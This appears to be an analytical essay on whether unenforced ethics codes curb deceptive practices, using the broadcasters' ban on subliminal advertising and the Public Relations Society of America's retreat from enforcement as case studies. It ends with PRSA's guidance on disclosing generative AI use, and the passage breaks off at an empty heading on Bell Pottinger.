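# Do Unenforced Professional Ethics Codes Restrain Deceptive Uses of New Technology?

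## What an ethics code can do without penalties

An ethics code is a written set of conduct rules that a profession, industry or company adopts for its members or staff. Doctors, lawyers, engineers, pollsters and advertisers all have them. In the United States, the American Bar Association adopted its first code in 1908, and every major engineering society had one by 1915, according to Luegenbiehl and Davis's *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (1992). In *Ethics Codes*, Sampford and Breakey distinguish codes that only list a profession's values from codes that give detailed guidance on concrete situations. Frankel (1989) described a third type, the educational code.

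Professions and industries often write a new rule when a new means of deception appears, such as fake social media accounts, undisclosed payments to influencers, or deepfakes (realistic synthetic video, images or audio of people saying or doing things they did not). Breaking the rule often brings no penalty, either because the code provides for none or because nobody applies it. Scholars dispute whether such unenforced codes change what people do. Meine and Dunn (2010) reported little agreement that codes produce more ethical behaviour, and noted that some scholars expect codes with a disciplinary process to work better.

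### The enforcement ladder

A sanction is a penalty for breaking a code. Sanctions run from nothing at all to the end of a career:

| Step | What happens to the member |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Nothing formal, whatever the wording of the rule |
| Private reprimand | The association rebukes the member in confidence |
| Public censure | The association publishes the member's name and the breach |
| Expulsion | The member loses membership but can usually go on working |
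| Referral to a regulator | The association passes the case to a public authority, which can investigate, sue or fine |
| Loss of a licence | A licensing board or court forbids the member to practise |

Reprimand, censure and expulsion are the tools of self-regulation, in which an industry or profession makes and polices its own rules. Censure and expulsion need the backing of a public authority that can act when someone ignores the self-regulatory body. Lichtenberg (1996), in *What Are Codes of Ethics For?*, showed how far American professions differ here. The American Medical Association's harshest penalty is expulsion, and an expelled doctor may carry on treating patients unless a state board revokes his licence. For lawyers, each state's supreme court adopts a code as a binding court rule, so a breach can end in disbarment. Enforcement is among the weakest in engineering. An engineer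 who breaks her society's code is unlikely to face even formal censure, Luegenbiehl and Davis wrote, and most American engineers have no licence to lose.

### How a code might work anyway

Lichtenberg defended codes against the old objection that they are useless because good people don't need them and bad people ignore them. Most people, Lichtenberg argued, are neither. They stray when the temptation is large, the harm looks slight and the violation has little consequence for them, and considerations well short of punishment can influence them.

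Even without penalties, professionals can learn from an ethics code what counts as wrong, but how much they learn depends heavily on the wording. The medical association's principles once condemned "sexual misconduct" without indicating what the term covered, so a doctor could read the rule and feel sure that it did not apply to them. A later version specified that sexual contact during the physician-patient relationship is misconduct.

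A code can also remind people of standards they already hold. Lichtenberg's example is a professor who regularly makes passes at his students. He might well agree that exploiting students is wrong, but he has never thought of his own conduct that way, and a written rule makes it harder for him to avoid doing so. She concedes that he may reject the description, but answers that people change gradually. Her evidence is the shift in attitudes to sexual harassment over ten or twenty years. This is weak evidence for codes in particular, since the law and public opinion were changing at the same time.

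A code may give employees a more practical benefit, which is grounds to refuse an employer's request. Luegenbiehl and Davis base their argument on the space shuttle Challenger. On the night before the launch in January 1986, Robert Lund, vice-president for engineering at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, opposed it because cold might cause the O-rings, which sealed the joints between the booster's segments, to fail. His boss asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer. Lund changed his mind, and the shuttle exploded, killing all seven people aboard. If he had objected on personal grounds, his employer could have treated his objection as a quirk and found somebody more agreeable. But if engineers in general put public safety first, an engineer can object *as an engineer*, and the employer must expect the same answer from her replacement. Luegenbiehl and Davis acknowledge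 that this works only if most engineers do act this way. The case is also awkward evidence for their argument, since such codes existed and Lund still gave way.

Finally, outsiders such as clients, journalists and regulators can hold a member to a published rule even if the association never does. In August 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the U.S. agency that polices consumer deception, announced that Google would pay $22.5 million to settle charges that it had put tracking cookies on Safari users' computers after telling them it would not. The complaint also cited Google's statement that it belonged to the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry group whose code requires members to disclose how they collect data. The penalty was for violating an earlier FTC settlement, so the code served mainly as evidence of what Google had promised.

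European law gives codes a more direct role. Under the EU's *Directive 2005/29/EC* (2005), a trader who advertises that he follows a code and then breaks it can be guilty of a misleading practice if the breach is likely to sway the average consumer's decision. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, so a code that lists only aspirations does not qualify. The British guidance *Unfair commercial practices* also lists failure to comply with a code's requirements as a misleading practice.

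### Why it might fail

Lichtenberg also argued that a code can help firms give up a profitable but dubious kind of advertising. A firm that gives it up alone loses business to its rivals, but if all firms give it up together, none loses ground. The case against codes starts from the same competition, because each firm would do better still if the others gave it up and it did not. Such a firm would be free riding, since it would benefit from the good name that the code gives its members without obeying it. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study of the American chemical industry, argue that a code can even become a "smoke screen", because outsiders find it harder to tell careful firms from careless ones once every firm has signed.

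A good reputation also attracts those who need it most, a tendency that economists call adverse selection. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested for it among websites that carried the privacy seal of TRUSTe, which certified sites for a fee. He used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. Its software gave each web form a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed, and it installed each site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware. Of 924 popular sites with the TRUSTe seal, 5.4% failed these tests, compared with 2.5% of some 528,000 without it.

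The rival seal BBBOnLine, whose staff vetted applicants more closely, did better, with three failures among 287 sites, though the numbers were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. It also had a backlog of applicants and later closed to new ones. When an early version of the study came out, TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. A better objection, which Edelman partly acknowledges, is that a site could fail his test and still obey TRUSTe's rules, because SiteAdvisor marked sites down for heavy emailing and intrusive advertising software, which those rules did not restrict.

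Members who join in good faith face competition from those who break the rules. A consultant who declines to run fake accounts may lose the client to one who will. Somebody can at least complain if that rival belongs to the same association, but the code does not apply to him if he never joined.

The FTC's *Online Profiling* (2000) addressed the problem of firms outside a voluntary code when the NAI first proposed its own. The founding firms made up over 90% of the network advertising industry by revenue and ads served. The Commission praised their principles but still asked Congress for a law, because it said self-regulation cannot reach "recalcitrant and bad actors, new entrants to the market, and drop-outs". Commissioner Swindle dissented, objecting that the majority could neither define nor identify the firms in the remaining 10%.

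Members leaving soon became the larger problem. The NAI had 12 members in November 2000, five a year later and two in 2002 and 2003, according to *The National Advertising Initiative*, a 2007 report by the World Privacy Forum, an American privacy group. Firms left and rejoined with no apparent consequence, and from 2002 the NAI also admitted "associate" members who did not have to follow its principles. In a later report, the World Privacy Forum found that most privacy self-regulation bodies from that first wave had disappeared.

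### When a breach pays

The economics of law enforcement offers a simple way to put these pressures together. Let G be what a member gains from a breach, r the chance that somebody reports it, s the chance that a report ends in a sanction, and L the loss that a sanction causes. A breach pays when

G > r × s × L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a consultancy can earn $20,000 by running fake accounts for a client. Somebody reports one such breach in 20 (r = 0.05), and one report in ten leads to public censure (s = 0.1), which costs the firm $200,000 in lost business (L). The expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.1 × $200,000, or $1,000, a twentieth of the gain. If the association censured every member reported to it, the expected penalty would rise to $10,000, but the breach would still be profitable because 19 in 20 breaches go unreported. At the original odds of censure, the firm would have to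 lose more than $4 million in business for the penalty to deter the breach.

A state that catches few offenders can raise the fine to make up for it. A voluntary association has much less room to do this, because its heaviest penalty is expulsion and it depends on dues from members who can quit, as Nash points out in *Industry Codes of Practice*. Losing a licence can be a much heavier penalty than expulsion, since disbarment could plausibly cost a lawyer millions.

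The formula leaves out conscience, which has a cost even when nobody finds out. It also leaves out the damage that a journalist or an angry client can do to a reputation without any help from the association. Write C for the cost of a bad conscience, q for the chance that outsiders expose the breach and R for the business lost if they do. The condition becomes

G > (r × s × L) + (q × R) + C

If newspapers expose one breach in 50 and exposure costs the consultancy $500,000, the expected cost of a breach rises by $10,000. The firm still gains $9,000 on average by breaching the code, so only conscience can deter it.

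When a code goes unenforced, s is zero and the first term vanishes, so any effect must come through the other two terms or through G. Clear rules and reminders could raise C, and a published standard could raise q and R. Grounds for refusal reduce what an employee stands to lose by saying no. King and Lenox describe another source of pressure, the embarrassment a chief executive feels when a closed meeting of peers reveals that the firm is lagging. Those who defend codes without penalties and those who expect them to fail disagree largely about the size of these quantities, which takes evidence to settle.

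### What counts as evidence

The record of sanctions is a poor guide to how much misconduct occurs. Suppose that two associations each punish five members a year (the numbers are again invented). In the first, members commit 20 breaches, somebody reports half of them, and half of the reports end in a sanction. In the second, members commit 500 breaches, somebody reports a tenth of them, and a tenth of the reports end in a sanction. The records are identical, but the second association has 25 times as many breaches. The short list of members whom the Public Relations Society of America punished before it gave up enforcement could therefore reflect either few breaches or little policing.

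A sanction rate is useful only if it is clear what the sanctions are divided by, such as complaints, members or estimated breaches. Edelman found that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required any member to change anything as a result. That is a sanction rate of zero, but it does not show that every member followed the rules.

A compliance rate, the share of observed conduct that meets the code, is better evidence. A researcher measures it by sampling advertisements or accounts and checking them against the rule, independently of complaints. But even a high rate does not show that the code had any effect. TRUSTe required sites to let users unsubscribe from email, which a federal statute also required, and to encrypt card numbers, which the card networks also required. A site that met both rules might have done so without TRUSTe.

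To measure a code's effect, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it, which requires a comparison group. Non-members are the obvious choice, but they are an imperfect match because firms choose whether to join. A code that has no effect can look harmful if it attracts the worst performers, or effective if it attracts the most conscientious. Following both groups over time removes some of this distortion. King and Lenox did so for the chemical industry and found no sign that members of its programme improved faster than other firms.

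### Why new technology makes it harder

Ethics codes can lag behind the practices they cover. The NAI's code defined personal information as data that could identify, contact or locate someone, such as a name or telephone number. That definition dated from the 1990s, and the World Privacy Forum objected that by 2007 advertisers could follow a person's behaviour without learning a name. The internet policy group CDT (2008) told the FTC that some companies were using "Flash cookies" to override consumers' choice to refuse tracking, a practice the industry's rules did not prohibit.

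Detection also gets harder, which lowers r. The FTC noted in 2000 that advertising networks were mostly invisible to the people whose browsing they recorded, and people rarely complain about what they cannot see. This problem is acute for deceptive technology, since a fake account works only as long as nobody recognises it as fake.

The norms themselves can also be unclear. When Luegenbiehl and Davis read the engineering codes as Lund might have read them, they found less guidance than they had hoped for. One code tied safety to "accepted standards", but this use of O-rings was so new that no standards existed. None of the codes made clear whether "the public", whose safety came first, included the astronauts. An unenforced code depends most on conscience, but a professional can sincerely believe that an old rule does not cover a new tool, and so have no qualms about using it.

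## Subliminal advertising and the broadcasters' code

American broadcasters seem to have obeyed at least one unenforced rule. In 1958 their trade association's code banned subliminal advertising, which uses messages too brief or faint for people to notice. Nobody searched for breaches, yet subliminal commercials have hardly ever appeared on American television. The code's role is less clear, because the technique did not work and broadcasters had other reasons to avoid it.

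### Vicary's popcorn claim

In September 1957 James Vicary, an American market researcher, announced that he had raised sales at a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey, with messages that nobody in the audience noticed. For six weeks, he said, a machine had flashed "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coke" on the screen for 1/3000 of a second every five seconds during the film. *The Subliminal Scares* (Elliston, 1997) gives the claimed increases as 58% for popcorn and 18% for cola.

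Vicary had no control group and never published the study in a scientific journal. After other researchers failed to reproduce the effect, he admitted he had made up the results to revive his failing firm. The encyclopedia entry *Advertising, Subliminal* reports that nobody has replicated any study offered as evidence that subliminal messages work in a setting like advertising. It also cites Charles Trappey's 1996 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), which found a negligible effect.

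In the autumn of 1957, though, politicians had to allow that Vicary might be right. William Dawson, a Republican congressman from Utah, warned that if used for politics the technique would be "made to order for the establishment and maintenance of a totalitarian government". According to the trade weekly Broadcasting Telecasting (1957), about 20 members of Congress wrote to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters.

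Ordinary viewers seem to have worried less. The FTC told the magazine it had received some inquiries but few complaints. In May 1958 Ralph Haber, a Yale researcher, found that 42% of the public had heard of subliminal advertising. Those who had were evenly split on whether it was ethical, and 69% said they would watch a programme even if they knew it contained subliminal messages.

### How the ban came about

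In early November 1957, all three television networks denied using the technique. ABC also promised not to broadcast subliminal messages until it had full information about their effects. In mid-November the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), then called the National Association of Radio and Television Broadcasters, asked stations that subscribed to its television code to hold off too. Broadcasting Telecasting's *NARTB Warns on SP, 'Horror'* (1957) reported the resolution, in which the association told subscribers to refer any proposal to use the technique to the code's review board. In a memo that Elliston quotes, the NAB called the public's reaction "a very serious problem".

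The FCC was more hesitant. Its chairman, John Doerfer, told members of Congress that the law barred it from censoring broadcasts, though it did look at a station's advertising when the licence came up for renewal. He was not sure that the FCC had full jurisdiction. Later that month the agency only advised stations to use "caution".

In January 1958 Vicary demonstrated his process to the FCC and several members of Congress in Washington, hoping to get it onto television. He assured them that it was "a very weak persuader". All three networks had already banned it, according to Motion Picture Daily's *FCC Shown Subliminal* (1958). The NAB did not add a ban to its code until that spring. Silverglate's *Subliminal Perception and the First Amendment* (1990) quotes a later edition of the code, which covered any attempt to convey information through "messages below the threshold of normal awareness".

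In early November the trade weekly Broadcasting Telecasting checked and reported that no television station had used subliminal advertising. Two weeks later, its article *New Subliminal Era Slips In While Audience Not Looking* reported that WTWO in Bangor, Maine, had been sending subliminal messages for two months. The station put the words "WRITE W-TWO" on one frame in every 250 to see whether viewers would send more mail. Its president, Murray Carpenter, could not see the message, though his engineer said he sometimes could. Carpenter had noticed no effect on the mail but was continuing the test. The NAB had asked only code subscribers to stop, and his station may not have been one. He had also written to Doerfer to offer his findings. A station that kept quiet could probably have continued unnoticed for much longer.

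Two radio stations had broadcast messages that listeners could just about hear. WCCO in Minneapolis inserted phrases of up to five syllables into music and pauses to promote its own programmes. KLTI in Longview, Texas, sold similar spots to a shoe shop and a car dealer. A rule about messages below the threshold of awareness might not have covered either station's practice.

### Subscription and the seal

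The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) television code took effect in March 1952 and had gone through eighteen editions by 1975, according to the list in *The Television Code* (1975). It covered programmes as well as advertising, including children's television and horror. Stations chose whether to subscribe. Subscribers could show the code's "seal of good practice" on screen. The NAB could withdraw the seal from a station that broke the rules, but stations did not need it to keep their licences and continue broadcasting.

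In late 1957, more than 300 of the nearly 500 commercial television stations on the air subscribed to the code. The seal's value to them is doubtful. That year the NAB also offered the seal to some 20 film companies, and one producer asked whether it would help to sell American programmes abroad. The association's president, Harold Fellows, thought it might, "if we can tell them what it means".

The NAB expected to have monitored two-thirds of the code's subscribers by the end of 1957 and planned to reach stations in small communities the next year. But Broadcasting Telecasting did not say how many stations had passed, so we cannot calculate a compliance rate from its report. In one case the magazine reported, Fellows said the board had not acted on alleged violations by KCOP, a Los Angeles station, because the station was being sold to a group that had pledged to follow the code.

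The ban on subliminal messages got less attention than that. In *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages*, published in a New York University law review in 1982–83, Schiller says that the NAB provided no means of enforcing the ban and never looked for breaches. The first claim is too strong, since the NAB could in principle withdraw the seal for breaking any rule. For the second, Schiller relies on Wilson Bryan Key, a campaigner who claimed that advertisers hid the word "sex" even in election campaign buttons. But Charles Adams of the American Association of Advertising Agencies made a similar admission at a federal hearing in 1981. He said that, as far as he knew, nobody was reviewing commercials for subliminal content, and that there was no point because the industry was confident that none existed.

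### Alleged breaches

The few known cases came to light because somebody announced them or viewers complained. In 1962 a CBS announcer told the national audience of the game show *To Tell the Truth* that the programme's credits contained subliminal messages. Viewers and the FCC complained, and the network said the announcement was a hoax.

The most serious case came just before Christmas 1973, when hundreds of stations carried a television commercial for a children's game called Husker Du that contained frames with the words "Get it". The NAB's code office alerted stations that the commercial broke its rules, and most cut the frames, according to a *New York Times* report quoted by the blog The Analog Age. The distributor, Premium Corporation of America, also warned stations after complaints. Its marketing manager, Sam McLeod, called the frames "an honest mistake" and said he had missed them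 when he approved the commercial. The company also blamed a young man at the production house.

Stations were cutting the subliminal frames from the commercial by late December, about a month before the FCC condemned the technique. This is the best evidence that the code had some effect. Its staff could reach hundreds of stations quickly. However, removing the frames cost stations almost nothing, because they could still run the rest of the commercial and keep the advertiser's money. The code had also failed to keep the commercial off the air initially.

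In January 1974 the FCC declared subliminal messages contrary to the public interest and added: "Whether effective or not, such broadcasts clearly are intended to be deceptive." As late as 1971 it had allowed them in entertainment programmes, reasoning that the law on undisclosed sponsors applied only to commercials. But the 1974 statement was a public notice, which lacked the force of a regulation, and the FCC made an exception to it in 1978. It let a station in Wichita, Kansas (KAKE-TV, according to Time) broadcast a hidden message that urged a murderer, unsuccessfully, to contact the police chief.

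Schiller telephoned the FCC and the FTC in September 1981. An FCC compliance officer said that questions came up periodically "but no one has been caught doing it yet". The FCC routinely passed such inquiries to the FTC, where a staff attorney referred Schiller back to the FCC's policy statement. The attorney said the FTC would need proof to act, both that an advertiser had used the technique intentionally and that it had significantly affected commerce. No rival advertiser had complained since 1974.

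Schiller took this as a sign that regulators were ignoring a widespread practice, but offered little evidence of one beyond claims like Key's. The 4A's, the advertising agencies' association, finds no evidence in *Of Sex and Ice Cubes* that anyone ever used subliminal advertising widely. The association has an obvious interest in saying so, but its account is more plausible than Schiller's because the technique does not work.

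### How an antitrust suit ended the code

In 1979 the Justice Department sued the NAB under the antitrust laws. The suit challenged the code's limits on commercials, such as the number of minutes a station could sell in an hour, but not its ban on subliminal advertising. The government argued that stations were pushing up the price of advertising time by agreeing to sell less of it.

In March 1982 Harold Greene, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that one of the limits was illegal. That limit kept advertisers from promoting two or more products in a commercial shorter than a minute, so a company with two products to sell often had to buy more time than it wanted. The NAB settled the rest of the case later that year and abolished the code in early 1983.

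The suit is indirect evidence that stations obeyed some of the code's other rules, because limits on advertising time could not have raised prices if every station had ignored them. But these limits benefited broadcasters as a group by making advertising time scarcer and more expensive, so obeying them is little evidence that a code can hold members to something against their interests. Lichtenberg argues that codes let rival firms give up a profitable practice together, but the ruling shows that a court may strike down such a code as an agreement among competitors.

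### What could explain the restraint without the code

The simplest explanation for stations' long-run compliance is that subliminal commercials were worthless. When a breach gains a station nothing, even a small chance of embarrassment is enough to deter it. If Vicary had been right, stations would have had more reason to break the code, because advertisers would have paid well for a technique that raised sales by 18% and that few people could detect. AI persuasion does change minds in experiments, so it would put more strain on a voluntary rule.

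In 1957, however, nobody could be sure that the technique was worthless, though some FCC engineers questioned whether television could show an image for 1/3000 of a second, since a single half-frame lasted far longer. Vicary said he had solved this problem but would not explain how. Still, ABC's promise to wait for more information suggests that the network had not dismissed the technique as useless.

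Dependence on a licence better explains the early restraint. In late 1957 a cinema chain paid $7.6 million for a television and radio station in Kansas City, as Broadcasting Telecasting's *The Week in Brief* reported. Much of that price must have been for the right to broadcast. If losing the licences would have cost the owner $5 million, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing them meant an expected cost of $5,000, for a technique with no proven benefit. The FCC could deter station owners without a clear rule, simply by leaving them unsure what it would do at renewal. As Silverglate points out, however, it had no power over the advertiser and could penalise only a broadcaster who knew about the message. That would have protected the stations that unknowingly ran the Husker Du commercial, but not a network that adopted the technique as a policy.

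Broadcasters also faced the threat of legislation. Representatives Jim Wright and Craig Hosmer introduced bills in 1958 to penalise subliminal advertising on television, and Wright tried again in 1959. The bills died in committee. The industry's promise to abstain may have made a law look unnecessary, in which case the code was useful to broadcasters whether or not it changed what they aired. Dawson, however, had argued that the FCC had no reason to delay a ban when most of the industry already agreed.

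Licensing and attention from Congress were probably enough to deter the networks, which had renounced subliminal advertising before the NAB banned it. The code could have made more difference to small stations like the one in Bangor, which had less to lose and attracted less notice. But its reach was weakest among them, because roughly two in five stations did not subscribe.

The NAB's ban on subliminal messages ended with the code in 1983. Silverglate still listed the association's rules among the current restrictions in 1990, which suggests that the change drew little notice. The FCC's 1974 notice remained in place, and FindLaw's *Subliminal perception* shows that federal regulations still referred to it in 2025. The federal alcohol bureau also banned subliminal techniques in drink advertisements. No wave of subliminal commercials followed the end of the code, which is what one would expect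 if other pressures and the technique's uselessness had been the main restraints.

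## Public relations: dropping enforcement in the US, expelling a firm in the UK

Broadcasters gave up little when they renounced subliminal messages, but public relations firms have more to lose when they promise not to disguise who is speaking. Praise for a company tends to be more convincing from a customer or a citizens' group than from the company itself. In 2000, American practitioners abandoned their system for punishing colleagues who broke their code. In 2017, the British trade body expelled one of the country's best-known firms, which collapsed eight days later.

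### Fifty years of confidential cases

The Public Relations Society of America (PRSA), founded in 1948, adopted its first code in 1950. *PRSA & Ethics*, a history by two senior members, Whitman and Guthrie, describes the complaint system that developed after the society began requiring members to help enforce the code in 1959. From 1962, a nine-member grievance board investigated complaints, a six-judge panel in each district heard the cases, and PRSA's directors had the final say. After 1970, the grievance board could also handle minor matters by having a lawyer write to the member for an explanation. Depending on the reply, the board either opened an investigation or put the letters in the member's confidential file.

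The bylaws prohibited publicizing the grievance board's actions. Michael Cherenson, who chaired PRSA in 2009, wrote on its blog that the case information was "never to be viewed by anyone, even the accused". A private reprimand under such a rule does a consultant almost no harm, since no client or rival hears of it. L in the deterrence condition is therefore close to zero no matter how often the panels convict.

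PRSA rarely sanctioned its members. By Whitman and Guthrie's count, it considered 232 cases in its first 50 years of enforcement, investigated more than 65% of them and formally sanctioned 11 members. That is 4.7% of the cases considered and at most 7.3% of those investigated. Six of the 11 sanctions came before 1973 and followed a court's finding against the member. PRSA's own investigations led to only five sanctions between 1974 and 2000.

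PRSA issued very few sanctions for its size. It had 20,266 members in early 2000, and presumably fewer in earlier decades. If membership averaged between 10,000 and 20,000 over those 26 years, which is a guess, PRSA issued one sanction for every 52,000 to 104,000 years of membership. At that rate, someone who belonged for a 40-year career would have had between a one in 2,600 and a one in 1,300 chance of ever being sanctioned.

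Other officers give different numbers. Cherenson counted four sanctions in 232 cases. Bob Frause, who led the rewriting of the code, told the Seattle newspaper The Stranger in late 2000 that PRSA dealt with up to 20 violations a year but had reprimanded only 10 members in half a century. Outsiders cannot check the counts because the files are secret, but none is higher than 11.

Whitman and Guthrie add that most of the allegations were groundless, and that most early complaints concerned business practices rather than ethics. If so, even a fair tribunal would have imposed few sanctions. But Frause's account suggests another reason sanctions were rare. Members under suspicion denied everything, blamed their subordinates and threatened the ethics board with expensive lawsuits. "We simply could not get to the truth," he said. Complaints that the board could not prove would have ended without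 sanctions, as groundless ones did.

Most misconduct also seems never to have reached PRSA. In a survey of members in early 2000, about 30% of the 2,099 respondents, or roughly 630 people, said they had observed misconduct. That is nearly three times the number of cases PRSA had considered in 50 years, though the comparison is loose because some of what they saw probably involved non-members or broke no rule in PRSA's code. Respondents said that somebody had reported 53% of the misconduct, presumably to an employer in most cases.

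### Why PRSA gave up enforcement

In 1999 PRSA hired the Ethics Resource Center, a Washington consultancy, to help revise the code. Among members who answered its survey, 76% favoured revoking membership for failing to meet the code's standards, and 88% favoured rejecting applicants who would not commit to the code. Only 10.4% of members replied, and those who completed the 79-question survey probably cared more about ethics than those who did not.

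PRSA's leaders were less united. In October 1999 they asked delegates to the society's assembly whether the code should be strongly enforced or rely on voluntary compliance, and the delegates split evenly. Participants in 18 focus groups thought enforcement desirable but possibly impractical. The argument continued through three years of revision. Whitman and Guthrie write that the "culture of punishment" was still in place until a week before the new code went to the directors. Advocates of education then won by asking whether PRSA wanted to be known for how many people it expelled or for teaching good practice.

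The practical case against enforcement was that PRSA could not compel evidence and had no money to defend lawsuits. Public relations is also unlicensed, so an expelled member can keep working. Cherenson cited the Society of Professional Journalists, which he said had paid a large settlement after naming names in a teaching document. He argued that enforcement could not work unless the industry accepted licensing or paid for a legal defence fund.

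The case for education rested on Whitman and Guthrie's view that members generally had little understanding of what unethical conduct was. The new code therefore came with examples, such as a ski manufacturer's representative who gives a magazine columnist expensive skis, or a member who runs a "grass roots" campaign for undisclosed interests. Lichtenberg's point about specific wording supports adding examples, but PRSA could have added them and kept the penalties.

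PRSA's directors kept one power, to expel anyone whom a court had convicted or a government agency had sanctioned for conduct that broke the code. The pledge for new members in PRSA's *Member Statement of Professional Values* still referred to "a consequence for misconduct". In return for giving up the tribunals, Frause won the ethics board, which the old rules had forbidden to talk to the press, the right to comment publicly on a member or a firm and point to the clauses they might have broken. Used freely, that power could have deterred more misconduct than the secret reprimands had.

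Even so, Frause admitted that an enforceable code would be the best way to police the industry, and said he would consider federal regulation. Ten years later, in PRSA's *Pull Stunts Like That and Word Spreads Fast*, Marisa Vallbona, the ethics officer of PRSA's San Diego chapter, described what the change meant for her. Colleagues told her about a man who had telephoned a rival agency's staff at work, spread rumours about their boss and tried to hire them on the spot. Another agency had passed off somebody else's work as its own. Vallbona wanted to see the culprits punished but could only hope that word would get around. One reader defended the policy because competitors could use false accusations to ruin each other.

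### Fake blogs, paid tweeters and front groups

PRSA could offer little beyond advice when new forms of disguised promotion appeared. In January 2005, *USA Today* revealed that the Education Department had paid the commentator Armstrong Williams, through the public relations firm Ketchum, to promote its schools policy. That April, PRSA issued an advisory telling commentators to disclose such payments. Its president, Judith Phair, also wrote to the FCC about prepackaged news, which broadcasters could air as though it were their own reporting. She opposed further rules, saying that existing ones and "vigorous self regulation" would achieve full disclosure, although PRSA had stopped enforcing its own code five years earlier.

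The best-known case came in October 2006. A blog called "Wal-Marting Across America" followed a couple named Jim and Laura as they drove a motor home across the country, parking overnight at Walmart stores and meeting contented employees. BusinessWeek then revealed that Working Families for Wal-Mart had sponsored the trip. Farsetta, in *Front Group's Fake Blog Just One of Wal-Mart's Recent Woes*, calls the organization a front group because Walmart funded it. Walmart's public relations firm, Edelman (not the Edelman who studied privacy seals), created the blog, and "Jim" was a *Washington Post* photographer.

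Edelman knew the rules. PR News pointed out that the firm had helped write the code of the Word of Mouth Marketing Association (WOMMA), which included the words "You never obscure your identity". Edelman's chief executive, Richard Edelman, had also criticised another firm for hiding its part in a video that mocked Al Gore, according to the trade publication O'Dwyer's. PRSA had addressed front groups in its code as early as 1963 and published an advisory against them in 2004.

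After the fake blog was exposed, Richard Edelman took the blame for the firm. CNNMoney's *Wal-Mart PR firm pulls fake blog stunt, and runs for cover* (2006) noted drily that it made business sense to do so and spare the client. By 20 October he had ordered every employee to take a class on social media ethics and announced a 24-hour advice line. Two other pro-Walmart sites added full bylines, which showed that they were written by Edelman employees. One of them had previously signed herself only "Miranda", according to Jack O'Dwyer's Newsletter (2006).

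On 1 November, WOMMA ruled that Edelman had broken its code and put the firm's membership under review for 90 days. MediaPost's *WOMMA Puts Edelman On Probation* lists the conditions, which included stopping any similar programmes, training all staff and documenting the results. The consultant Shel Holtz, in *Edelman's WOMMA membership under review*, noted that the firm could be expelled if it failed to comply. He praised WOMMA for doing what PRSA had never had the courage to do, for instance in the Ketchum affair. A reader replied that PRSA had been just as quiet in the 1980s, when the Securities and Exchange Commission accused PRSA's own president of insider trading.

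WOMMA's review probably changed little at Edelman, though, since the firm had already announced some of the measures the association asked for. Edelman did not immediately lose its client either. In late October it was still the lead firm on publicity for Walmart's discount prescription plan.

The blogger debradejong (2006) wrote that PRSA and WOMMA had refused to take action against Edelman. This proved premature for WOMMA, but her account of PRSA is consistent with its rules. PRSA admits individuals, not firms, and its directors could expel only people whom a court or agency had already dealt with. Its ethics board could have criticised Edelman publicly, the power Frause had bargained for.

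By 2009, PRSA's reticence was a matter of policy. That year it condemned a series of deceptions as "malpractice" under its code but named none of the firms. A technology publicity firm had allegedly told interns to write favourable reviews of clients' computer games, and another had allegedly offered clients a "stable" of paid tweeters. A lobbying firm had reportedly sent letters to constituents on another organisation's letterhead, and critics accused interest groups in the health care debate of hiding behind front organisations. Cherenson asked whether investigating agencies was a good use of members' dues or "tilting at windmills".

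Steven Silvers, a PRSA member for 23 years, replied that the organization was posturing. He wrote that most people in the business thought its code irrelevant, "if they even know or care that it exists". He offered no figures, and the evidence for the code's influence was equally weak from Cherenson, who had heard anecdotally that some agencies made employees sign it. Both men could have tested their claims by comparing the number of undisclosed endorsements at agencies that required a signature with the number at agencies that did not.

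The FTC did act on a case that closely matches the first one on PRSA's list. In August 2010 Reverb Communications, a Californian firm that publicised video games, settled charges that its staff had posed as ordinary customers in reviews on Apple's iTunes store. The firm had to remove the reviews and promise not to repeat the practice, but paid no fine.

Some members later tried to bring penalties back. In 2018 Susan Hart and Mary Beth West campaigned for bylaws that would hold PRSA's own leaders to the code. They complained, among other things, that PRSA had promoted a sponsor without disclosing that the sponsor had paid $30,000. According to Bulldog Reporter's *PRSA members' sweeping ethics-reform proposals rattle board leadership* (2018), West said that the ethics board could only educate members and had no power to judge a breach. PRSA's chair replied that a committee was already working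 on its own proposals. That October PRSA (2018) announced a grievance procedure and a new definition of a "member in good standing", and four other amendments failed.

*By-Laws of Public Relations Society of America, Inc* (2022) allows PRSA's directors to expel a member for conduct "contrary to the best interests" of the profession, so PRSA could now remove somebody for running fake accounts without waiting for a court. But its main page on the code, *Ethics for an Evolving Profession*, still states that "emphasis on enforcement" has been "eliminated" and that PRSA is unlikely to gain or seek government-backed power to impose sanctions.

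### Guidance on AI

PRSA has also responded to generative AI with advice. Its first guide, *Promise & Pitfalls* (Staley, Dvorak and colleagues, 2023), came out a year after ChatGPT, and PRSA (2026) dates the second edition to its October 2025 conference. Andrea Gils Monzón, a PRSA director who worked on the update, summarises it in PR News' *PRSA Updates AI Ethics Guidelines for 2025*. It advises practitioners to disclose AI use when it has significantly shaped content, decisions or interactions, especially if knowing about it could affect people's trust. They need not always disclose it when a human has meaningfully shaped the final product. The guide also includes questions to ask AI vendors and warns against "astroturf" campaigns in which AI-written letters mislead legislators about public opinion.

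The advice is specific enough to teach people something, but it lets practitioners decide whether the audience would care, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to decide that it would not. Cherenson, a panellist in PRSA's *Member Mondays Recap* (2026), said that "responsibility remains with the professional".

There are no data on whether members follow the guide. The closest figures are on employers' policies, from a 2025 survey by the Global Alliance, an international federation of public relations associations. PRSA's *Ethically Navigating the Waves of AI Integration*, published in September 2026, reports that 39.4% of organisations had guidelines on the responsible use of AI and 38% had none. In the same article, PRSA's ethics board and Baylor University report on a two-round survey that began with 33 senior practitioners. Respondents named financial pressure, lack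 of time and demands for efficiency as the main obstacles to ethical decisions about AI. More education does little to relieve these pressures.

### Bell Pottinger

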